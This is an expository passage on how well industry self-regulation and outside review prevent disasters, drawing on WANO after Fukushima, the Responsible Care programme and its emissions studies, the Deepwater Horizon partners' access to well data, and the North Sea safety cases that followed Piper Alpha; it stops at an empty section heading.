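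None of the teams warned about flooding. They may have lacked access to what TEPCO knew, flood design may have been outside their scope, or they may have shared TEPCO's assumptions. More than one of these could be true.

A company that deceives government inspectors can deceive visiting engineers too. Concealment has also occurred outside TEPCO. In February 2012, after a South Korean reactor lost all AC power for 12 minutes, the station manager hid it from the regulator and his own head office. TEPCO was also slow to share its tsunami estimates with the authorities. According to *Lessons from Fukushima*, a report by the campaign group Greenpeace, TEPCO told NISA of a possible tsunami above 10 metres only four days before the accident.

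But hiding the estimates would have mattered only if the reviewers had wanted to know about tsunamis, and their findings were mostly about other things. They also could have asked about flooding without seeing the estimates. The research body had published its warning in 2002, and anyone at the plant could find out how high it stood above the sea. In 1991, seawater from a corroded pipe had spread through Unit 1's turbine building and disabled an emergency generator.

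There is much better evidence that the reviews were too narrow in scope. A month after the accident, WANO's chairman, Laurent Stricker, acknowledged that WANO had applied the lessons of past disasters to how operators run reactors but not yet to reactor design (Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011)). WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO", but admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and, to some extent, design (World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*). More IAEA reviews might not have helped, since the agency's operational reviews take place only at a government's request and treat good design as a prerequisite (IAEA).

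INPO found that the Fukushima plants were in good condition on the morning of the accident, with well-maintained equipment and well-organised work spaces. A team reviewing operations could honestly have given them a good report.

Scope is only part of the explanation, because WANO was also supposed to spread the lessons of accidents elsewhere. Felgate's 2011 slides list earlier natural events at nuclear plants, under a heading about whether the industry should have been better prepared. One was the 1999 flooding of the French plant at Blayais, which Japanese operators knew about, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank. A reviewer could have asked what TEPCO had learned from Blayais or Madras without evaluating the height of the wave its plant was designed to withstand.

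**Shared assumptions.** INPO reviewed the accident in 2012 with WANO's participation and concluded that Fukushima's preparation for a severe accident was in many ways similar to that of many other plants around the world. An earlier WANO survey supports this. Six days after the tsunami, WANO told all its members to check whether their plants could cope with floods, power loss and conditions more severe than they were designed for. The responses revealed 218 gaps involving equipment that would be needed after an earthquake but was not rated to survive one, 203 involving procedures that plants needed to write, revise or start using, and 151 involving improperly stored equipment for managing a severe accident. WANO's reviewers came from these same plants, so they were not well placed to criticise weaknesses that their own plants shared.

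This argument applies better to the general belief that a severe accident was very unlikely than to the figure of 5.7 metres, which came from a Japanese method and a Japanese assumption about where earthquakes happen. The Carnegie Endowment argues that TEPCO and NISA might have predicted a massive tsunami if they had followed international practice. If so, some foreign engineers could have recognised the danger if anyone had asked them to check.

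Most likely, the teams didn't examine flood design because it wasn't their job, and it wasn't their job because almost everyone in the industry thought the designers had dealt with it. The process failed at looking, one of the five steps of detection. If the teams had looked, they might well have failed to recognize the problem, as happened with the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

### What the regulator missed

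NISA had powers that WANO lacked, including the power to keep a reactor shut, which it had used in 2002. But it failed to review TEPCO's tsunami studies or make sure that tsunami modelling tools met international standards (The New York Times' *Fukushima Could Have Been Prevented* (2012)).

The Japanese regulators had an earlier chance to examine the risk of a plant losing all AC power when, in March 2001, the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power and its emergency diesel generators failed to start. They told TEPCO to investigate whether the same could happen at its plants. TEPCO replied that this was very unlikely because it maintained its equipment properly, and that it could deal quickly with any such event. The regulators accepted the answer and closed the matter, and neither side considered what would happen if the power stayed off.

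New guidelines in 2006 required operators to reassess their plants against earthquakes, and their final reports also had to cover tsunamis. In the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010), NISA still described the seismic reassessment of existing plants as ongoing.

TEPCO made the regulator's job harder. It admits that it strongly objected to making severe-accident measures compulsory because it feared the cost. It also worried that admitting a need for them would alarm the public and help opponents who were suing to revoke the plant's permit. Yet it relied on the regulator's judgement instead of looking for problems itself. Since the regulator was in turn accepting TEPCO's assurances, the two checks were much less independent than they appeared.

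### WANO after the accident

WANO's members unanimously approved a set of reforms at a meeting in Shenzhen in October 2011. Felgate's 2012 list has twelve changes. The main ones for reviews were:

| | Before 2011 | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between station reviews | Six years, often missed | Four years |
| Follow-up visit | In most regions | Halfway between reviews |
| Scope | Mainly operations | Also emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and some aspects of design |
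| Rating | No common grading process | An assessment or grading process |
| Head offices | Some reviews, including TEPCO's | A review of every member within six years |

A shorter interval between reviews makes it more likely that a team will visit while a company is withholding bad news. TEPCO finished its 15.7-metre calculation about 32 months before the tsunami, and a review during those months could have helped only if somebody asked about flooding. If reviews fall at random times, the chance of one in that period is 44% with a six-year cycle and 67% with a four-year cycle, and a two-year cycle makes it certain.

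WANO struggled to decide how far its teams should go into design, and the scope was still unsettled in 2013, when the journalist Will Dalrymple interviewed its leaders. By 2018 it had settled on a modest role. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the teams use information about a plant's design in their reviews, but that WANO does not evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. According to the Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), the teams check whether a plant properly manages the design features that its safety depends on.

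A team working under these rules at Fukushima Daiichi before the accident would probably have asked how the staff would cope if every source of power failed. Asking that alone could have done a lot of good, but the team probably would not have told TEPCO that the tsunami height it had designed the plant for was 10 metres too low.

The reforms did less to strengthen WANO's power over its members. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011), an item on an industry news blog, mentioned "sanctions to apply for non-compliance", but Felgate's twelve changes do not include sanctions. Reviews also stayed confidential. WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, called in 2012 for them to be published. Its incoming chairman, Jacques Regaldo, told Dalrymple that this would not happen soon because, like INPO, he thought confidentiality kept people candid. He also would not release the results of a review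 of WANO's own offices.

WANO did put more money and people into the work. Dalrymple reported that its staff would grow from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 by 2014, and Regaldo said that no reactors were still failing to report mishaps. In 2015, a WANO team visited the Ohi plant, where managers had been making changes to meet Japan's new safety rules. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, the team found that these changes had accidentally made the plant less safe during shutdowns. This is WANO's own account of its success, but it is a good example of visitors noticing a problem that the operator had missed and new regulations had helped cause.

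WANO has since declared all twelve projects delivered. It is harder to tell whether reviews now happen on time. In a 2023 briefing to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, WANO presented a schedule of station reviews every four years and head-office reviews every six, but the schedule doesn't show whether those reviews took place on time. On its website, WANO says more cautiously that it has "moved towards" the four-year interval. There seems to be no public figure for 2025 or 2026 to compare with Felgate's count of 21 late stations.

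## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies soon found that the public held it against all of them. Their own polls showed that people couldn't tell one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

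The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. The association's members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, made most of the industry's output. Each had to adopt the programme to remain a member. The association hoped that better conduct would improve public opinion of the industry.

### What members promised, and who checked

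Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with the local community, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and the safe use of products by customers. They required firms to follow these practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices.

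Each year, companies assessed their own progress and sent the association the results, signed by their chief executives. At first they had no deadline for carrying out the codes, as Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice*, and only a consultant who added up all the members' figures saw each firm's results. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving one of its committees the names of slow firms. Board members and staff then urged those firms to do more. Some reportedly resigned, but the association says it expelled nobody.

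One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association thought embarrassment worked best, and held thousands of meetings a year where executives could compare notes. But executives can only embarrass a competitor if they know it is behind, and for the first seven years the association withheld individual companies' results from them.

The nearest thing to a peer inspection was an optional review, introduced in 1994. A consultant assembled a team of managers from the chemical industry and selected outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team questioned staff, walked around the plant and talked to its neighbours. It checked whether the company had, say, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan was any good. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half the members had gone through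 a review. (INPO, by contrast, inspects every American nuclear plant and can turn to a federal regulator if the owner ignores it.)

### Members cleaned up no faster than non-members

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

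King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each weight, they used the inverse of the smallest spill that a company must report, so a chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and subtracted this from what it did emit:

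relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score means a facility is dirtier than similar ones. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight, and measured how much the average improved from one year to the next. They compared members' improvement with non-members', controlling for differences such as size and how dirty they already were. They also used a fixed-effects model, which removed every lasting difference between firms or facilities and so relied on the few that joined or left during the period.

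| Comparison, 1990–1996 | Effect of membership on yearly improvement | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, members against non-members | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Firms, fixed effects | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
| Facilities, members against non-members | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Facilities, fixed effects | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

All four estimates are negative, meaning members improved more slowly, but the effects are small. The figure of −0.045 is about a ninth of a standard deviation in firms' yearly improvement. King and Lenox are cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, and more confident that it didn't make members improve faster than other firms.

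King and Lenox also compared emissions before and after the programme's launch. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that the programme drew the attention of campaigners and others to the firms outside it. Another possibility is that something unrelated pushed non-members, which were mostly smaller, to cut their emissions in the same years.

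### Did membership make firms worse, or did worse firms join?

A scheme that doesn't check its members is open to adverse selection, in which poor performers join to share its good reputation. They have the most to gain from membership, much as people who expect to fall ill have the most to gain from health insurance. For example, a firm with a dirty plant is more likely to be sued, and as a member it can argue in court that it followed accepted industry practice.

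Membership may also create moral hazard by making a firm less careful, as insurance can for nuclear operators. In both cases members look worse than non-members, but the scheme has changed firms' conduct only if there is moral hazard.

King and Lenox found that firms that were members in 1990 were dirtier than non-members, even after allowing for their size and line of business. Members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because the association had existed since 1872 and imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, most of whom had presumably joined for the lobbying. Firms that joined after 1990 are a better test. They were also dirtier than non-members, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving. Members may also have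 reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They also criticised the data that King and Lenox had used to estimate the size of facilities in earlier years, because facilities report changes in their output inconsistently. One whose output fell by 20% from the previous year might write 0.8, 8 or 80.

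Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't affect pollution at the plant under study (economists call these instrumental variables). In their example, political pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join, including its plant in Louisiana. Nothing has happened in Louisiana to make that plant cleaner or dirtier, so any later change there is more likely to come from the programme. The method fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and then installs it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume this rarely happens, and their statistical tests didn't reject the assumption.

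The working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. In an ordinary regression, members' plants polluted about 20% more than other plants by this measure. Correcting for which firms chose to join reduced the gap to between 3% and 5%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. On these figures, most of the difference came from the kind of firm that joined.

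The version that Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published in 2013 reached a harsher conclusion. It used a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over the same years. After a similar correction, it found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so joining would have offset nearly four years of that decline.

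The working paper suggests that worse firms joined, and the published version suggests that membership also made firms worse. The result depends so much on the sample and the details of the method that it is probably best not to rely on the exact figure. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut members' emissions is much stronger, since neither study found a reduction for the average member.

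### Schemes that expel members

If adverse selection is the problem, a scheme that expels poor performers should attract better ones. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that the more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while the cleaner firms tended to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who didn't comply.

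Lenox rightly offers this link as speculation, because there were only four programmes and they differed in other ways, including the industry they served. An industry with cleaner firms may find it easier to be strict.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which represents companies that store and deliver chemicals, launched its own code in 1991. Nash reports that it expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to have their environmental policies checked, and nine more after it voted in 1998 to require inspections by an outside firm. It expelled all twelve for refusing scrutiny rather than for failing an inspection.

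The distributors were strict because their suppliers wanted them to be. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on the companies that handled their products, and distributors were tired of facing a different audit from every supplier. A study of 16 manufacturers found large differences in how seriously they took the programme inside their own plants, but all 16 had begun to audit the safety of their carriers. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short. Manufacturers could not put the same pressure on one another because they did not buy from their competitors.

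### The move to outside certification

Responsible Care became stricter in the 2000s, partly under pressure from its members' customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their main suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade the carmakers that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford wanted an independent auditor. The academic criticism may have helped too. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report according to which his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

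By October 2002, the association had told its critics that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle article *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member needed third-party certification.

To be certified, a firm has to pay the auditor, document its procedures, give up staff time for the visit and correct what the auditor finds. Under the distributors' scheme, a company with a deficient system had a year to fix it and then had to pay for a second inspection. Such requirements may improve a scheme's membership, because they are hardest on firms that have been doing little.

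Resignations make it harder to tell whether certification works. Suppose that eight members emit 100 tonnes each and two emit 200, for an average of 120. If the two dirtiest resign to avoid the auditors, the average falls to 100 without any plant becoming cleaner. Researchers therefore have to follow particular plants from before certification to after it, and compare them with plants outside the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) does this for emissions, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Even then, it is difficult to credit any change to the auditors alone, because the new management system and the security programme began only a few years before certification became compulsory.

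### Emissions are not accidents

Responsible Care was a response to a catastrophe, but the studies of pollution measure what factories release in an ordinary year. King and Lenox chose emissions partly because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a single firm. A plant can leak a little solvent every day and still have excellent emergency valves, or emit almost nothing until a tank bursts. The programme's codes on process safety and emergency planning could therefore have worked well without affecting the emissions figures.

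There is some evidence that they did. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined accidents at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that members' safety improved. Like the same economists' 2013 pollution study, it corrected for which firms chose to join. The result is considerably more favourable to the programme than those of the pollution studies, and it covers years when no member needed outside certification. One possible reason is that an accident is expensive for the firm that has it, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A company therefore has more reason to use what it learns from competitors about preventing explosions than about reducing emissions.

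The study covers accidents serious enough that companies had to report them to the federal workplace safety agency. The threshold was at least one death or three people in hospital, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* These accidents resemble Bhopal more than routine emissions do, but they are far smaller. No American chemical plant had an accident on Bhopal's scale in those years, so the study can't show whether Responsible Care made one less likely.

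## Deepwater Horizon and the partners who could see the well data

Oil companies often own wells jointly, so one company's mistake can cost another far more than it would in the chemical industry. The Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico had three owners. BP held 65% and ran the drilling, Anadarko Petroleum held 25%, and MOEX Offshore, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Mitsui, held 10%.

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas rushed up the well and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven of the 126 people on board died. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana determined in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015) that about 3.19 million barrels of oil entered the Gulf before a cap stopped the flow on 15 July. It was the largest spill in American waters, about twelve times the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989.

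### A failed seal and a misread test

President Obama appointed a commission to investigate the disaster. A chapter from its investigation, *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, says that BP paid a little over $34 million for the lease in 2008 and knew relatively little about the geology. BP hired Transocean to provide the rig and most of the crew, and Halliburton to cement the well.

By April 2010 the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well temporarily. The cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep oil and gas out, according to the *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. Nobody may ever know exactly why it failed, but some of Halliburton's own tests had shown that the mixture was unstable.

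On 20 April, the crew ran a negative pressure test, in which workers lower the pressure inside a well and watch for anything leaking in. The test clearly showed a leak, but BP's supervisors misread it, apparently in part because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced members of Transocean's crew. The crew then missed more signs during the last hour before the blowout. By the time they activated the blowout preventer, a device on the seabed for sealing the well, oil and gas had already passed it.

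### What the partners could see

The rig sent readings ashore, where Anadarko and MOEX could open them, but it is much less clear whether anyone at either company was looking at them. In July 2010 an Anadarko spokesman said that the company had nobody on the rig and that BP had not consulted it about decisions there, according to Petroleum News' *Possible Anadarko liability for some spill costs causes concern*. He blamed BP's execution, not the well's design. BP had already billed Anadarko $272.2 million, so Anadarko had a strong reason to distance itself from BP's decisions.

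Anadarko's investors challenged its claim that it had no part in the well's design or procedures. A federal judge let part of their case go ahead in 2013, gCaptain reported. A year later Anadarko proposed to settle for $12.5 million (Beeson, 2014, *Anadarko's $13M Deepwater Horizon Settlement OK'd For Now*), which doesn't establish who was right.

The main trials over the spill didn't settle the matter either, because the judge, Carl Barbier, considered what Anadarko knew or could find out irrelevant and excluded evidence of it. The owners' contract gave BP "the exclusive right and duty" to conduct operations and made BP an independent contractor that its partners could not direct. Barbier ruled in 2011 that any access to information Anadarko may have had did not oblige it to intervene, so Anadarko had not been negligent, whether or not one of its engineers had been watching.

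The Deepwater Horizon case weakens the hope that companies that share data will also watch for danger. BP's partners could look at the well readings, but doing so gave them no power to stop the work. If a partner had started giving BP instructions, it might have found it harder to argue afterwards that BP alone was responsible for the operation.

Watching the live data might not have helped much. BP's supervisors misread the pressure test with the crew standing beside them, and an engineer in an office could easily have made the same mistake. The investigators' charts show unusual pressures in the drill pipe from 9:01 p.m., 48 minutes before the blowout at 9:49. In that time, somebody at Anadarko would have had to notice the pattern, understand it, reach the right person on the rig and persuade the staff of a more senior partner to stop.

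An earlier review of BP's plans would have had a much better chance of preventing the blowout. Richard Sears, the commission's scientific adviser, said that in some ways the blowout began in early 2009, when BP first designed the well. Although BP kept changing its plans until the last minute, partners with a right to review the design and object to changes would have had months to do so.

### A bill for a well they didn't run

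The owners paid very different civil penalties under the Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution:

| Owner | Share of the well | Role | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 65% | Operator | $5.5 billion |
| Anadarko | 25% | Non-operating partner | $159.5 million |
| MOEX | 10% | Non-operating partner | $70 million, plus at least $20 million of environmental projects |

BP and MOEX settled with the government, while Anadarko went to trial. The law makes a well's owner liable even if it did nothing wrong, and allowed a penalty of up to $1,100 a barrel, or about $3.5 billion for the whole spill. Barbier weighed the extreme seriousness of the spill against Anadarko's lack of fault and charged $50 a barrel:

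3.19 million barrels × $50 = $159.5 million

He doubted that a higher penalty would prevent accidents. It might only discourage companies from investing in wells that others run, although he accepted that a substantial penalty could make them choose their operators more carefully.

Anadarko's larger payment was to BP, $4 billion in October 2011 to settle their dispute over the costs of the spill. The court also estimated what the owners had saved through the decisions that contributed to the blowout: about $1.5 million by skipping a check on the cement, $10 million by choosing an unsuitable fluid, and $2 million by not repairing the cement. Anadarko's quarter of these savings was about $3.4 million, less than a thousandth of what it paid BP.

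Anadarko had little reason to expect a $4 billion loss. If it had expected one, it would surely have sent somebody to check. Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP Has Settled Its Clean Water Act Penalty Claims* (2015), a law firm's note, says that before this case the government had almost never pursued non-operating owners over a spill. BP's offshore record in the Gulf was also reportedly excellent, although the company had had a fatal refinery explosion at Texas City in 2005 and a large pipeline leak in Alaska in 2006.

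The contract weakened the incentive further. For 18 months, Anadarko refused to reimburse BP, arguing that BP's gross negligence released Anadarko from its share of the costs. gCaptain's *Anadarko Ordered to Pay $159.5 Million for Deepwater Horizon Spill* reports that Barbier found BP grossly negligent in 2014, but Anadarko had settled by then. If Anadarko read the contract correctly, partners could avoid their share of the costs when an operator behaved worst, which is when their scrutiny would be most useful.

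### Lessons that didn't reach the rig

Transocean had recently had a similar near miss elsewhere. The lessons from it might have helped the Deepwater Horizon crew, but Transocean didn't pass them on.

Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well off Australia, which blew out in August 2009 after its cement seal failed. The Australian inquiry declined to criticise Halliburton because the operator had overall control of the cementing. It found that nobody required or expected Halliburton to do more than follow the operator's instructions. The President's commission, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), saw this as another example of poor communication between operators and the specialists they hire. Like Anadarko, Halliburton could know something about the danger and still leave the responsibility to another company.

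Transocean had reviewers survey the Deepwater Horizon's crew about safety between 12 and 16 March 2010. They judged the rig "relatively strong" in many of the core aspects of safety management, but 46% of those surveyed thought that some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The reviewers also warned that Transocean's crews probably believed they were aware of every hazard when they weren't. The warning fit what went wrong five weeks later, but it was too general to give anyone a reason to distrust a particular pressure test.

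Michael Morris, who ran an electricity company that belonged to INPO, told Claims Journal that with a strong self-regulatory body in place, "these lessons would have been shared long before" the accident. He is probably right that such a body would have circulated a report of Transocean's near miss, but the crew might not have acted on it. Even with INPO, the nuclear industry didn't learn from experience elsewhere in time for Davis-Besse.

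### Why the commission wanted an INPO for oil

The commission recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute modelled on INPO to supplement government inspectors. It did so partly because the government could not match the industry's salaries or range of technical knowledge, and so was unlikely ever to have enough inspectors who understood deepwater drilling as well as the people doing it.

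Oil companies also shared the losses from one another's accidents. The commission thought the whole industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depended on its worst performers. BP's spending on the spill also showed that oil companies could afford an inspectorate. It ran into the tens of billions of dollars, hundreds of times INPO's annual budget.

The institute would staff its inspections much as INPO does. Companies would report their audit scores to their boards and insurers, and make their contractors follow the same safety rules. Since there were far more offshore operations than nuclear sites, the institute would start with the riskiest, such as wells in very deep water or unfamiliar rock. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the commission's staff also wanted the institute to be able to give rewards and impose sanctions.

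The commission wanted the proposed safety body kept separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), although API was the obvious host because it already wrote many of the industry's technical standards. API was also the industry's main lobbyist, and it regularly opposed safety rules that would cost its members money. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning what almost every operator could already meet. This weakened federal regulation too, because the Interior Department often adopted API's standards as rules. When the well blew out, no federal rule governed the negative pressure test.

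API had also spent years resisting a rule that would require every offshore operator to show that it had a complete safety management system. Many of the same companies already worked under such rules in the North Sea.

API's Erik Milito replied that the commission had done workers a disservice by "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan (2011), in *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). One accident is weak evidence about an industry, but the commission also counted 79 losses of well control in the US part of the Gulf between 1996 and 2009, and found that US offshore workers died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked between 2004 and 2009.

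### Why oil companies are harder to inspect than power companies

Nuclear operators run a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told the commission that oil companies keep moving to new places and bringing in new technology. He thought they could borrow INPO's principles but seemed to doubt they could copy the whole model. An engineer visiting a well in unfamiliar rock may know less about it than an engineer visiting a nuclear plant knows about a reactor like her own.

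An inspector may work for a company that would like to know how the well was drilled. Tillerson said that "safety is not proprietary", but Michael Bromwich, who headed the new offshore regulator, warned that companies might not want inspectors to see confidential technology. The commission added that oil executives would need assurance that cooperating on safety wouldn't expose them to antitrust claims.

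The division of labour also makes inspection harder, because no oil company does all the work of drilling a well itself. BP was the operator, but nine of the eleven people who died worked for Transocean, and the cement that failed was Halliburton's. An inspector who visited only BP's offices would have missed much of what mattered.

Oil companies also lacked a mutual insurer like NEIL, which requires a plant's owner to belong to INPO or show that it has arranged equivalent oversight. No owner has tried the second option. The law capped an offshore operator's liability for spill damages at $75 million, excluding clean-up, unless the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken a regulation. Congress considered raising the cap to as much as $10 billion, but smaller companies said they couldn't afford the insurance, and no change had passed by the end of 2010.

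The government had one advantage over its nuclear counterpart because it managed the oil on the public's behalf and could refuse to lease drilling rights to any company that stayed outside the institute. That power could have done for the institute what NEIL does for INPO, and it would also have dealt with free riders.

### What the industry built instead

The Interior Department issued its rule on safety management systems in the autumn of 2010, almost two decades after Britain adopted a similar approach. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that API was meanwhile developing its own deepwater safety programme. This became the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center is part of API, which gives it easy access to API's engineers, but the commission had specifically warned against this arrangement.

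Rivals cooperated more readily on equipment for stopping a spill. In July 2010, four of the five largest oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to start it. They wanted a system that could start deploying within 24 hours and capture up to 100,000 barrels a day from a well 10,000 feet underwater. Any operator in the Gulf could join, and nonmembers could pay for access. A second group, led by the contractor Helix, offered a smaller system for less money.

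This was easier than inspection because companies don't have to reveal how they drill or tell a competitor that its work is dangerous, and a company that doesn't pay can't use the equipment. But the equipment is useful only after a blowout. The commission noted that neither system could have contained the Ixtoc spill of 1979, when a rig collapsed on top of the well. It also worried that funding would dwindle, as it had for the spill research the industry promised after *Exxon Valdez*.

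Improvements in safety should be easier to measure in offshore drilling than in nuclear power, because smaller accidents are fairly common offshore. The 79 losses of well control before Macondo average between five and six a year. If the rate halved, one would expect about 14 in five years instead of 28, a difference that would be hard to attribute to luck. Researchers would still need to adjust for the amount of drilling, since the government suspended deepwater drilling after the spill.

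Even a large improvement in the usual safety figures could be misleading. BP said in its review of 2009 that it had cut injuries and spills by about 75% since 1999. These figures mostly count accidents like falls and small leaks, which have little to do with whether workers can interpret a pressure test correctly.

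## Safety cases in the North Sea after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. After the disaster, Britain changed how it regulated offshore safety, long before the Deepwater Horizon accident.

Earlier that day, maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that handled condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas. They covered the opening with a metal plate. The platform used written permits to track such work, but the night shift didn't know the valve was missing. When the other pump failed, they started the one with the missing valve, and condensate leaked and exploded. The firewalls could hold back a fire but not a blast. The fire pumps didn't start automatically because the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers. Two neighbouring platforms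 kept pumping into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, and about twenty minutes after the explosion a gas pipeline burst. Many of the dead had gathered in the living quarters to wait for helicopters that couldn't land.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the accident, and Cullen thought such visits were too superficial to test how safe it was. The regulations were also rigid and applied equally to every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SAFETY MANAGEMENT CHANGING IN U.K. NORTH SEA* (1991). An official can write a rule that requires a firewall, but can't know what would happen if a particular pump exploded beside that wall. The operator is much better placed to work that out, and Cullen wanted to make it do so.

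Lord Cullen's 1990 report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all, according to *Implementation of Lord Cullen's research and development recommendations*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) became the single regulator for offshore safety. The operators were pleased, as their trade association had proposed a single regulator and formal safety assessments to the inquiry, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *INDUSTRY EMBRACES CULLEN REPORT RECOMMENDATIONS*.

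New regulations that took effect in May 1993 required every installation to have its own safety case. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case. HSE could therefore keep a platform shut, whereas BP's partners at Macondo could see the well data but had no power to stop the work.

### From a gas leak to an accepted safety case

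On an imaginary platform, a compressor pushes gas into a pipeline. The operator wants to show that the danger to its workers from a leak there is as low as reasonably practicable.

Its engineers first list the ways that gas could escape, such as a failed seal. They then estimate how often this would happen and how bad it would be. Suppose they expect one serious leak every 50 years, a 5% chance that the gas ignites, and four deaths if it does. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

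0.02 leaks a year × 0.05 × 4 deaths = 0.004 deaths a year

The operator then considers further safety measures. Under British law, it must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose that faster gas detectors and shutdown valves would halve the expected deaths, preventing 0.04 deaths over their 20-year life. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £80,000. If it treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds six times the benefit, it must spend up to £480,000. A £300,000 system would therefore be compulsory, even though it costs nearly four times the calculated benefit.

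The detectors and valves then go on the platform's list of safety-critical equipment. The operator sets a standard for each item, such as how quickly a valve must close, and an independent verifier examines whether the equipment meets it. The finished argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator knows how gas could escape | A hazard study by engineers and crew; leak records from similar platforms |
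| A leak is unlikely to cause an explosion | Data on leaks and ignition; calculations of how the gas would spread |
| The valves will close in time | Test results and the verifier's own examination |
| Workers can reach safety | Calculations of heat and smoke along the escape routes; results of drills |
| No other reasonable measure remains | A list of the measures the operator rejected, with their costs and benefits |

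The operator submits the case, and the regulator's specialists assess it and raise objections. After acceptance, the operator must keep the case up to date. Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* says that the regulator must accept any revision involving a material change before the operator makes that change. Operators originally had to resubmit the whole case every three years. The government revised the regulations in 2005, partly to reduce this burden, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, and operators now review their cases thoroughly about every five years.

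### What HSE's objections changed

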